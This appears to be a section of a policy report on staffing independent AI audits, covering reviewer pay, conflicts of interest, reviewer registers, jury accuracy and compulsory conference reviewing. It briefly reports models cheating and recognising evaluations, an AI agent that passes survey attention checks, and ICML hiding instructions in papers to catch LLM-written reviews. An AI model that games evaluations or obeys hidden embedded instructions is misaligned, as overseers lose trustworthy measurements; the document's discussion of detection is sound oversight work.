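*Rewarding Volunteers* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2014) reports a field experiment with the American Red Cross that offered people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. All three amounts made people more likely to give blood, with larger effects for larger amounts, and people did not give less in the long term. Similarly, Chetty and his colleagues found that after the $100 payments stopped, reviewers who had been offered them were no slower than reviewers with the same deadline who had never been offered money.

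Not all the evidence agrees. *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) reviewed experiments and found that incentives had no effect on whether people donated, according to *A fair exchange*, an article on paying kidney donors. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, found that only the more valuable rewards worked in Argentina. But even in these results, small rewards failed to help, which is a milder problem than the damage in Haifa.

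The way organisers present a reward may explain some of the difference. The gifts to blood donors looked like thanks, whereas the students in Haifa were paid per answer and could see how low the rate was. An organiser who can't afford proper fees might therefore do better to cover volunteers' expenses and give everyone the same modest gift than to pay a dollar or two per report. Nobody seems to have tested this on people who review AI systems.

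Donors also usually got their reward for turning up, whether or not staff accepted their blood. Macis points out that this gave them less reason to lie about their health. An audit body could similarly pay candidates for the day of their interview, even if they disclose a shareholding that rules them out.

Lacetera, Macis and Slonim also studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives. The abstract, which Blattman quotes in *Markets in bloody everything*, attributes a substantial part of the increase in donations at drives with rewards to donors who left nearby drives that offered none. AI evaluation is a small field, so an evaluator that raises its pay may likewise just take specialists away from another. Higher pay increases the total amount of evaluation work only if it brings in people from outside the field or persuades those already in it to work more.

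### METR's trouble recruiting developers

METR found a different limit to what payment can achieve when it studied whether AI makes programmers faster. It recruited experienced software developers as participants, and like auditors, they had to do skilled work under conditions they might dislike. Each developer listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

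In the first study, published in 2025, METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour. It paid $50 an hour in a larger study that began later that year. In February 2026, METR reported that recruitment had become harder because more developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided.

The lower rate may also have discouraged some developers from taking part, although METR thinks the main reason was that they didn't want to work without AI. Pay and AI tools changed at the same time, so the two studies can't show how much each mattered. Whatever the cause, METR was losing the developers and tasks that AI probably helped most, so its results likely understated the benefit.

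An audit could have the same selection problem. If reviewers have to work on a locked-down computer, sign a broad confidentiality agreement and publish nothing for a year, a higher fee will attract more applicants, but mainly people who don't mind those terms. Academics who need publications may still refuse. Relaxing the publishing restriction could attract more of them than doubling the fee, and it would cost less.

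### Paid reviewers who use AI

An organiser who pays for human judgement may get an AI system's judgement instead. Soon after the launch of ChatGPT, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) hired 44 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes to detect pasted text and trained a program to recognise AI writing. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model.

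Piece rates reward this kind of shortcut, but the researchers didn't vary the pay, so their study can't show whether higher pay or an hourly rate would have made it less common. Someone paid by the hour could also let a model do the work and claim hours they didn't work.

The same researchers later tried to discourage the practice, in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025). When they gave no instructions about AI, about 30% of workers used it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half, though workers could still type out a model's answer by hand.

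Other work from 2025 suggests that the problem has spread well beyond Mechanical Turk. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed people on a platform popular with social scientists, and 34% said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive respondents. Organisers can no longer rely on such checks to show that a person did the work.

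Using AI isn't always wrong. METR's investigators, for example, used AI agents to study the Hugging Face attack and told readers so. Undisclosed use is worse, because the organiser then can't allow for the model's mistakes. If a developer's chatbot writes the ratings meant to test it in an audit, those ratings will miss any weakness the chatbot can't recognise. Confidential material may also leak if a reviewer pastes it into an outside service.

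Forum AI tries to prevent careless work by using well-known experts instead of anonymous raters, and expects them to protect reputations they have built over decades. It offers no data on whether this works, but economists slowed down less when their journal published their turnaround times, which suggests that reputation can matter. Well-known experts may also be busy, which would give them more reason than most to let a model write the first draft.

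### Errors in commissioned benchmarks

Even experts who receive large sums make mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published in 2025. To attract questions, they offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors could also become co-authors of the paper.

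FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, then examined the chemistry and biology questions and reported in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong* (2025) that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The exam's organisers also checked questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disputed roughly 18%. Neither figure counts only mistakes, because some of the disputes concern questions on which specialists disagree.

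FutureHouse pointed to the way the organisers selected and reviewed questions, rather than the prizes. A question could be accepted only if the leading AI models of the time got it wrong. Reviewers didn't have to verify a contributor's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes.

The rule about defeating the models can produce a high error rate even when contributors are careful. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong official answer. The models will appear to fail nearly all of these 50, because a correct response won't match the official one. If the models also fail 20% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those get through. The share of accepted questions with a wrong answer is then

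50 / (50 + 190) ≈ 21%,

up from 5% among the submissions. As models improve, the problem gets worse. If they failed only 5% of the sound questions, about half the accepted questions would be wrong. Unpaid contributors would have produced the same result if they had made mistakes at the same rate.

In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems it had commissioned from mathematicians. The new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The errors show that when experts are hired to write difficult questions, others still need to be hired to check them. They aren't evidence that payment made the mathematicians careless, since there was no unpaid version for comparison.

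These errors matter in an audit because they can hide a model's dangerous capabilities. A model that answers a biology question correctly loses a mark if the official answer is wrong, so it looks less capable than it is. If 20% of the official answers are wrong, even a model that answers every question correctly scores only 80%, and a developer whose safety rules take effect at 85% would never have to apply them.

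### What a second checker adds

An organiser with money to spare can pay a second person to check the same items. How much this helps depends on whether the second checker notices what the first one missed. Suppose 20% of the items in a test are wrong, and each checker catches 70% of the errors and so misses 30%. If the two work independently, and someone properly corrects every error they find, the share of items that remain wrong is

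0.20 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 1.8%.

In a test with 1,000 items, the first checker would find 140 of the 200 errors, and the second would find another 42, leaving 18. But if both checkers miss the same errors, the second adds nothing and the share is

0.20 × 0.30 = 6%,

or 60 wrong items. Most real pairs of checkers would fall somewhere between these results, because some errors are hard for everyone.

Two independent checkers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91%. The peer-review trials give little reason to expect that a higher fee would raise a single checker's rate from 70% to 91%, so the money would probably be better spent on a second checker with different training. A chemist and a statistician, for example, are less likely to overlook the same mistake than two chemists from the same laboratory.

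Reviewers who secretly use the same AI model could easily miss the same errors, so an organiser who pays two of them might not get two independent opinions. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that answers written by AI were more alike than answers written by people.

This is hard to notice, because close agreement looks like good work. When checkers are independent, the organiser can estimate the total number of errors by multiplying the numbers that each found and dividing by the number that both found. In the first case above, each finds 140 errors and they have 98 in common, which gives

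140 × 140 / 98 = 200,

the correct total. If they find exactly the same 140, the formula gives 140, and the organiser concludes that no errors remain when there are still 60. Planting some errors of various kinds before the check would reveal the problem, since both checkers would miss some of the same planted ones. The organiser could then replace one of the checkers with someone who works differently, instead of paying both of them more.

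## Are there enough qualified people without ties to the companies?

Paying a second checker helps only if there is a suitable person to hire. Strict independence rules could exclude much of an already small workforce, but if the rules are loose, anyone who dislikes a report could dismiss it by pointing to its writers' interests.

Brundage and colleagues note that many experts hold equity in frontier companies, and worry that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. Most of the expertise is inside the companies, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), which expresses hope that the FRONTIER Act would create a market that draws some of it out.

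*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, disagrees. It argues that evaluators need a different culture, different friends and different career prospects from developers' staff, and that METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute ensure none of these. The writer has an interest in the argument, because the essay suggests that donors fund ControlAI instead. One reader replied that financial regulators also hire from Wall Street because expertise is rare, and that critics should point to bad decisions instead of associations. That standard is fair only if outsiders can examine the decisions, and much of the evidence behind an AI audit is confidential.

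### Salaries and shares

Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that people with the right mix of technical and governance skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing. Evaluators have had to raise the salaries they offer. In an advertisement online by April 2025, METR offered researchers $158,000 to $276,000. *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, posted in March (METR, 2026), offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and more for exceptional candidates. Both ends of the range rose by about 60%, although the two jobs may not match exactly. METR offers security engineers even more, $328,000 to $579,000, in *Platform Engineer, Application Security*.

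These salaries are close to what developers pay. Business Insider reported in 2025 that visa filings showed base salaries of roughly $200,000 to $530,000 for technical staff at OpenAI and $300,000 to $690,000 at Anthropic. The filings covered only a few dozen foreign employees, but they make plausible the claim in METR's *Careers* that its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI labs.

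The big difference in pay is shares, which a non-profit can't offer. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A few very large awards probably raise that average, and employees can't always sell their shares. Even so, someone who chooses METR over OpenAI could give up shares worth several times their salary.

A public fund could not easily close this pay gap. If it had to match $1.5 million a year in shares, each assessor would cost $1.9 million instead of $400,000, and the 0.1% levy on Anthropic would pay for 34 assessors instead of about 160.

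People who have already made money at an AI developer can most easily afford to take an evaluator's salary. Unless they have sold their shares, they also have the most obvious conflict of interest.

### Six kinds of tie

An auditor who owns shares in the audited company loses money if a critical report lowers the share price. An auditor with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if the price fell 5%. Selling the shares removes the problem, but most frontier developers have been private companies, whose staff can sell only when the company allows it. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually can't cash out until after a certain period. But Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that she sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce any real or perceived conflict of interest.

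Hopes of a later job are harder to deal with, because the evaluator has nothing to sell and often nothing to disclose. A 25-year-old evaluator who hasn't applied to Anthropic may still avoid annoying the people who would interview them. The ControlAI adviser's essay gives examples of staff who left Apollo, including two co-founders who went to Goodfire and another employee who went to Google DeepMind.

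Former employees can be loyal to old colleagues or angry with them, and may also face legal restrictions. Barnes signed a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI, though she later received advice that it was probably unenforceable. But former employees know how a company works and which records to ask for. Auditors who limit their contact with a company can miss problems. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR, tested Anthropic's models and shared few details of its methods to stay impartial. Anthropic later concluded that exchanging more information beforehand would have helped the testers find worrying behaviour, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023).

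Friendships are common in a field whose members live mostly around San Francisco and London. The essay mentions a head of safety at the American government institute who had worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. An organisation can require reviewers to step aside when a partner or housemate works for the audited company, but it can't sensibly do so whenever they know an employee from conferences. A team should therefore include some people from outside these circles.

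Evaluators and developers have also shared funders. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave money to OpenAI and later to Apollo. METR now refuses donations from all employees of frontier companies, but its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Such funders have less direct influence than clients, but an evaluator that got most of its budget from one would have reason to avoid upsetting it. AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote audits, accepts donations from current and former developer employees below executive level, but this matters less because it doesn't conduct audits.

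Shared beliefs about AI risk are the hardest tie to judge, because critics accuse the same evaluators of opposite biases. David Sacks and others suspect METR of being too close to Anthropic, a company known for its warnings about AI. The ControlAI adviser complains that evaluators hardly mention extinction and so make the situation look less urgent than it is. An ambiguous log may look like deception to a reviewer who expects a catastrophe and like an ordinary software fault to one who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Excluding everyone with strong views would exclude many who chose this work because they were worried. Setting the criteria for failure in advance and including people who disagree about the risk both reduce the influence of these beliefs.

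### When auditors join their clients

Koivula and Tlaie say that research on financial auditing shows these incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. Studies of auditors and rating analysts who change jobs have had more mixed results.

*Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found larger unexplained accounting adjustments at American companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. Such adjustments can be a sign that managers are making profits look better than they are. But *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no clear sign of worse accounts at companies that had hired financial staff directly from their auditor. Neither study could assign the hires at random, and companies that recruit from their auditor may differ from others in many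 ways.

Credit ratings give better evidence of how people behave before they join a company they have been assessing, because several agencies rate the same company. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared departing analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The departing analysts were more generous than the other agencies to their future employers, but not to the other companies they rated.

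Kempf (2020) found in *The Job Rating Game* that investment banks were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been accurate, so the prospect of a job at a bank may have encouraged good work. The prospect of a job at an AI developer could have a similar effect on evaluators, since one who finds a flaw everyone else missed is an attractive recruit.

These findings are compatible because an analyst can be careful in general, to build a reputation, and still be generous to one company. That would justify stopping evaluators from joining a developer they had recently audited while leaving them free to join other developers. American law takes a narrow approach to financial audits. An audit firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

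If a credit analyst joins a company they rated, the law requires the rating agency to do a look-back review, which checks whether the conflict affected the analyst's recent ratings. Similarly, whenever an evaluator of AI systems left for a company they had audited, another team could repeat some of the evaluator's tests. This would discourage evaluators from doing favours for possible employers, while still letting them take jobs there.

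### Rules for people with ties

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and disclose any indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the audit would only have to disclose any equity they hold. Indirect holdings need separate rules because an ordinary index fund may contain shares in Google or Meta. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) is stricter and excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from any role in evaluating it.

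Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. But after a two-year wait, much of what a former employee knows about an AI company's systems will be out of date. Where a cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees could work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. For instance, someone who left OpenAI six months earlier might explain how its monitoring logs work, but wouldn't decide whether the monitoring was adequate.

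A lead auditor could then put its name on work done entirely by a subcontractor with a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. The lead would also need enough technical knowledge to challenge the subcontractor. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, and several of his co-authors work for evaluators that would have trouble hiring under stricter rules, so they are not neutral about how strict the rules should be.

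How many people a rule excludes depends mostly on whether a tie to one developer disqualifies someone from auditing the others. Suppose there are 300 qualified specialists outside the developers, and half have a tie to exactly one of the five American companies, 30 to each. Barring anyone with a tie from every audit leaves 150 people for each one, while barring them only from auditing the company they are tied to leaves 270.

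Now suppose 20 audits a year each cover five kinds of risk, and each kind takes 24 person-months, as in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI. The work required is

20 × 5 × 24 = 2,400 person-months,

or 200 people working full time. The narrow rule leaves enough people for this and the broad one doesn't. In practice even the narrow rule might be tight, because specialists also do research and can't easily replace one another. Lead auditors are less of a problem. If each could run two audits a year, ten would be enough, and a country should be able to find ten people without shares.

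But the narrow rule doesn't work well for shares. Someone who owns shares in OpenAI might profit from a harsh report on Anthropic, and Anthropic would have good reason to object. A reasonable compromise is to bar people with direct equity in any frontier developer from making the audit's main judgements, but to apply cooling-off periods only to companies a reviewer has worked for or audited.

### Enlarging the pool

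Training more people would help, but only if they stay. Suppose 100 newly trained reviewers join each year and a fraction *r* of the workforce leaves. The workforce stops growing when arrivals equal departures, at

*N* = 100 / *r*.

The pool of reviewers settles at 400 people if a quarter leave each year, and at 1,000 if a tenth leave. An organisation that trains reviewers but lets developers outbid it for them will be paying to train the developers' staff.

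Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Reviewers could then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or the control of misbehaving models. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors was already planning a code of conduct, training and eventual certification in 2023, according to Semafor. Its founders wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they examined. Although accreditation doesn't give anyone new skills by itself, it lets an auditor hire capable people from outside its personal contacts, which the field otherwise relies on. The examination should include finding planted faults in a realistic audit file, because someone can memorise a code of ethics without being able to read a training log.

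Universities are the most promising source of independent reviewers. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income. Secondment would suit professors best. They could spend a year at an evaluator and return to a guaranteed job, so they would depend less on a developer's goodwill. Graduate students are cheaper and more numerous, but also the most likely to want a job at a developer. Academics may also have grants, consulting work or free computing from the companies, and should disclose these.

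The large accounting firms have plenty of staff who have never worked in AI. These firms took an early interest in auditing AI, but EY's global technology chief told Axios that he didn't know technically how a firm would certify an AI system (*Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*, 2024). Accounting firms can still check records and governance, and engineering companies that test products have long experience with repeatable procedures. Employees of firms like these may have few personal ties to AI developers, even when the firm has large commercial ties, as Accenture does.

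Brundage told Kahn that he would form "dream teams" of people from an audit firm, a security-testing company, a safety non-profit and perhaps a university. Such a team would use scarce specialists only for the parts of an audit that need them. Its members also probably wouldn't all have the same friends or expect the same dangers.

Some of the most sensitive work needs security clearance. Many staff at national laboratories and defence contractors already have it, so recruiting from there would save months of vetting. But vetting checks for debts, foreign influence and dishonesty, so a cleared scientist could still own shares in a developer.

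AI tools could let the existing workforce do more audits. If reading documents and transcripts takes 60% of an audit and a tool halves that time, the whole audit takes 30% less time, so the same people could do about 1.43 times as many (1/0.7). The saving disappears if the tool is so unreliable that they have to reread everything. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, warned in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models are cheating more and learning to recognise evaluations. An auditor should therefore avoid relying on the audited company's own model, and should check a sample of any tool's work by hand.

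### A register of reviewers and their interests

Nobody knows how many qualified reviewers have no ties to the developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and at least quarterly reports on the field's total capacity. California's planned registry of evaluators, which Jefferson Public Radio describes, could be a starting point if it listed individuals as well as organisations.

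A useful register would record each person's tested skills, employers over the past five years, shares in any frontier developer, main sources of funding, and any agreement that limits what they can say. It would also show how many months a year they could work on audits, since even a leading expert with only two free weeks adds little capacity. Reviewers would report any discussions about a job with a developer as soon as those discussions began. Lead auditors' entries should be public. For specialists in biological weapons, the public register could give only totals, because a list of names would help spies and criminals.

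The totals would show where strict rules would still leave enough reviewers. If 80 security engineers but only four biologists were free to audit OpenAI, a regulator could exclude engineers with shares and still admit a biologist who disclosed theirs. Linking the register to the results of back-checks and planted faults would show whether reviewers with ties miss or excuse more problems than equally skilled reviewers without them. If they don't, a regulator could relax the rules that exclude the most people. If only shareholders do, it could keep the ban on shares and shorten the cooling-off periods.

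## Do drawn or compelled reviewers do competent work?

With a register like that, a regulator could draw reviewers at random or compel the people on it to serve. Neither method would be worthwhile if those reviewers missed faults that a hired specialist would catch. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do in AI audits, so the evidence has to come from juries, scientific conferences, armies and citizens' assemblies, and from old mathematical results about voting.

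### Majorities and rare skills

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote gets a yes-or-no question right. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote independently and each is right with probability *p*. The chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

adding up the terms for every *k* larger than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. If 11 reviewers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such reviewers the figure is about 98%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and adding people makes it worse.

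A reviewer's chance of judging correctly could be above or below 50%, depending on the task. Most careful people would do much better than 50% when comparing a release date with a checklist. But a flawed safety argument that a skilled team has written to persuade might fool most readers, and a panel would then be more likely to approve it than one person picked at random.

The reviewers also have to make their mistakes independently. Suppose that in half of all audits, everyone on a panel of 11 simply follows the expert who briefed them, and that this expert is right 60% of the time. The panel's accuracy falls to

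0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 75% ≈ 68%.

Having reviewers write down their verdicts before they talk to each other would preserve some of the benefit of using many reviewers, but not if the briefing has already misled them.

Majority voting is a poor method for technical testing, which often depends on one person noticing something. If one person in 20 could spot a particular flaw, the chance that a random panel of 12 includes at least one such person is

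1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

The panel would need 59 members to raise that to 95%. Reserving two places for people with the skill and filling them by lot would be much cheaper.

A panel of 12 could outvote the one member who spots a problem, so any single reviewer should be able to trigger a follow-up check. The lead auditor would then need time to investigate false alarms. If each reviewer independently raises a false alarm in one audit out of 20, each audit would have a 46% chance of at least one.

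### How often juries agree with judges

Juries are the best-studied example of people who are both drawn and compelled. Kalven and Zeisel (1966), in *The American Jury*, asked 555 judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials that juries heard in the 1950s. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the cases, if hung juries count half as convictions and half as acquittals. The jury acquitted a defendant whom the judge would have convicted in 19% of cases, and convicted one whom the judge would have acquitted in only 3%.

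Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated the comparison with just over 300 serious criminal trials from 2000 and 2001. Judges recorded their own verdicts before the jury announced its decision. Agreement was 75% overall, but ranged from 64% in Washington, DC, to 89% in Maricopa County, Arizona. Judges and jurors also rated each case's complexity, which explained little of the disagreement. Judges mostly seemed to need less evidence than jurors to convict.

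If jurors got lost in complicated cases, one would expect them to part from the judge more often in those cases, so this result is encouraging. But a judge can be wrong too, and some agreement happens by chance. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, left out the hung juries from the newer trials, which gave 77% agreement. Judges would have convicted in about 82% of these cases and juries did convict in about 70%. Two people who convicted at those rates without hearing any evidence would still agree in

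0.82 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.30 ≈ 63%

of cases, or 62% with Spencer's unrounded figures.

Spencer then estimated how accurate the juries were. If judge and jury are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77,

which gives *p* ≈ 87%. This is probably too generous to the juries, because judge and jury hear the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, which raises agreement without raising accuracy. The equation also has a second solution, *p* ≈ 13%. Common sense rules it out for juries, but agreement alone can't show whether two reviewers are usually both right or usually both wrong.

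The trial of Cameron Todd Willingham, described in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks, 2018), shows how a judge and jury can both be wrong. The state accused Willingham of murdering his children by setting fire to their home, and its experts testified that certain signs at the scene proved arson. The judge admitted the testimony, and the jury believed it. A month after the conviction, a leading organisation of fire investigators published a summary of tests in which those signs failed to distinguish arson from accident. The state executed Willingham in 2004. A study of how often judges and juries agree would have counted his trial as a success if the judge had also thought him guilty.

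An audit panel's agreement with the lead auditor is likewise limited evidence that the conclusion is correct, since both have read the same file. It is stronger evidence if the panel has first shown that it can find planted faults. The test should count false alarms as well as misses. With stronger assumptions, Spencer estimated that juries made both kinds of error, convicting about 25% of the defendants who were truly not guilty and acquitting about 14% of those who were guilty.

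A jury that disagrees with a judge may be applying different values rather than making a mistake. According to an encyclopedia article, *Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel traced 34% of disagreements to the facts alone and 21% to values alone, such as the jury's preference for a broader right of self-defence. Both played a part in the other 45%. An audit panel could also mix facts with values, by calling the evidence for a safety claim weak because its members dislike the risk. It should therefore decide separately whether the evidence supports the company's estimate of the danger and whether that much danger is acceptable.

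### Technical evidence in court

Studies of medical malpractice trials come closer to measuring juries' accuracy, because researchers can compare verdicts with confidential assessments by doctors who have no stake in the case. Hans and Saks report that these doctors generally agree with the juries. The doctors can also be wrong, but their opinions are better informed than a judge's.

The results are less favorable in experiments, where researchers can set the right answer in advance. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 jury-eligible adults read about a simulated child abuse case in which an expert described his own study of witnesses' memories. Some read a sound version of the study. Others read a version with one of three flaws: no control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or a biased experimenter. Readers rated the sound version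 above the one with no control group, but not above the other two.

These are the kinds of fault an auditor might find in a test of a model's biological abilities, so a panel of untrained citizens would probably miss many of them. But the readers in that experiment had no help, while a real jury hears lawyers attack the evidence and then discusses it. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* also found that signs of a study's quality had no effect on judgements of guilt, but its participants only read short summaries online and never deliberated.

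Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) used a setting closer to a real trial in *Individual versus group decision making*. Mock jurors heard two opposing experts, one with strong research and one with weak, and had to reach a unanimous verdict. All heard a cross-examination about matters such as the experts' credentials. Half also heard one that exposed the flaws in the weak research, which helped individual jurors side with the expert with the strong research.

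In discussions, groups were more likely to reach the sound verdict when the jurors who already favoured it talked more about the experts themselves and less about the research. Salerno and colleagues think remarks about the experts won over jurors who hadn't followed the science. Reaching the right answer this way is slightly worrying, because a wealthy AI developer can easily find someone with impressive credentials to defend a weak argument.

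Citizens can therefore probably judge whether evidence supports a claim if someone competent challenges it in front of them. The Foundation for Law, Justice and Society's *Complexity and the US Civil Jury* (2009) recommends tutorials during the trial, graphics, and evidence arranged by theme instead of by date. Hans and Saks also discuss the more controversial remedy of replacing ordinary jurors with a special jury better suited to the subject. For an audit, that would mean drawing reviewers from qualified experts.

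### Conferences that oblige authors to review

Machine-learning conferences already compel the kind of people an audit register would list to review papers. CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, had more than 30,000 authors in 2024 but only about 9,000 reviewers. For 2025 it required all qualified authors to review, with exceptions for parental leave, military service and some authors from other fields. The area chairs, who oversee reviewing, could flag a reviewer as "highly irresponsible" for offences such as submitting a one-sentence or AI-written review, but not for honest misunderstandings. The organisers could then reject the reviewer's own papers.

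The duty brought in many reviewers. *CVPR 2025 Insights #1*, by Paula Ramos of the software company Voxel51, reports the organisers' opening-session figures of 12,593 reviewers for 13,008 papers. If every paper had exactly three reviews in both years, the average load fell from about 3.8 papers per reviewer to 3.1.

Review quality also seems to have improved, as the share of reviews rated "below expectations" fell from 9% to 6%. The organisers rejected 19 papers for irresponsible reviewing. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*, CVPR would otherwise have accepted them.

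But compulsion alone can't explain the better ratings, because CVPR also introduced the penalties that year and raised the share of reviewers it honoured as outstanding from 2% to 6%. According to Ramos, authors could also opt out of reviewing with a simple form or email, without giving a reason, so many of those who knew they would do a bad job may have left. PhD students wrote the best reviews, which supports using graduate students to enlarge the pool of auditors.

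ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a narrower rule. In 2025 it asked each paper's authors to name one of themselves as a reviewer, with some exemptions, and required anyone with four or more submissions to review. ICML reports that over 99% of papers had at least three reviews by the time authors were due to respond. Compulsion can evidently get reviews delivered, but that figure does not measure their quality.

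For 2026 the organisers kept the duty to review and warned that reviewers who neglected it could have all their papers rejected. They also offered free registration to the best quarter of reviewers, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. Some reviewers agreed not to use AI language models. To catch those who broke the agreement, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 for each paper and hid an instruction in it, invisible to human readers, for a model to include them in its review.

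*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML caught 506 reviewers breaking its rules on LLM use. They had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. As a result, ICML rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 people who were reviewing as a condition of submitting them. The detection method works mainly on people who give a model the paper and copy out its answer, so more careful offenders probably escaped.

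Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the flagged reviews. Their figures also leave out the total numbers of compelled and willing reviewers under the no-AI policy, so readers can't tell whether compelled reviewers cheated at a higher rate. Still, the case shows that some experts will break a rule they have explicitly accepted, even when their own papers are at stake. An audit body can't reject anyone's papers, so it would have less to threaten reviewers with.

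Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, calls fully compulsory reviewing a "slow-acting poison". Zhong argues that some authors contributed only a small, specialised part of a paper and can't judge the papers a conference sends them. Others have no time, and if they can't decline they will do the minimum that keeps their own papers safe. Zhong has no measurements to support this, but conferences have begun to make allowances. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for language-processing conferences, copied CVPR's rule in May 2025 and by July was letting qualified authors ask to be excused if they lacked the relevant expertise.

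Zhong also argues that a penalty as harsh as rejection only works against blatant offenders. A lazy review that complains of too few experiments is hard to punish. NeurIPS, another large conference, tried a milder penalty in 2025. Late reviewers and their co-authors couldn't see the reviews of their own papers until the overdue reviews were in or the period for replying was nearly over. An audit body could similarly hold back part of a reviewer's fee until the lead auditor has accepted the work.

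Conference reviewers can have conflicts of interest. Slides from a 2025 conference, reported by the online forum CSPaper, suggested that reviewers who had also submitted papers gave slightly lower scores than those who hadn't. The gap was widest for reviewers with three or more submissions, and it mostly disappeared once area chairs made the final decisions. A drawn security engineer whose employer competes with the audited developer could have a similar bias, so a lead auditor should check the reviewers' work, as area chairs do.

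Letting authors name the reviewer restores some of the choice that compulsion was meant to remove. The ICLR conference said that for 2026 it would reject a paper if its nominated reviewer behaved irresponsibly, and *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* (2025) analyses how authors can reduce that risk. They will presumably nominate someone reliable, which suits the conference. An employer who had to send someone to an audit but faced no such penalty would be more likely to send whoever it could best spare.

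The conferences offer some reassurance about the part of an audit that involves judging whether evidence supports claims, since paper reviewers mostly do the same thing. They offer much less about technical testing, because a conference reviewer reads a handful of papers and seldom reruns the experiments, while a tester may need weeks of work on one model.

### What the military draft cost

Economists studied compelled work closely in the 1960s, when the United States was drafting soldiers for Vietnam. Oi (1967) argued in *The Economic Cost of the Draft* that the military budget left out much of the draft's cost. A conscript who would have volunteered for a higher wage loses the difference between that wage and his actual pay, which works like a tax on him. The Gates Commission, which President Nixon had appointed to plan for an end to the draft, took the same view in 1970 and recommended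 a volunteer force. The draft ended in 1973.

The scheme described earlier for compelling 240 experts a year would have the same hidden cost if it paid badly. At American jurors' rates, the experts would receive $300,000 in total. If it would take the $12 million suggested earlier to recruit them voluntarily, they would bear the other $11.7 million themselves.

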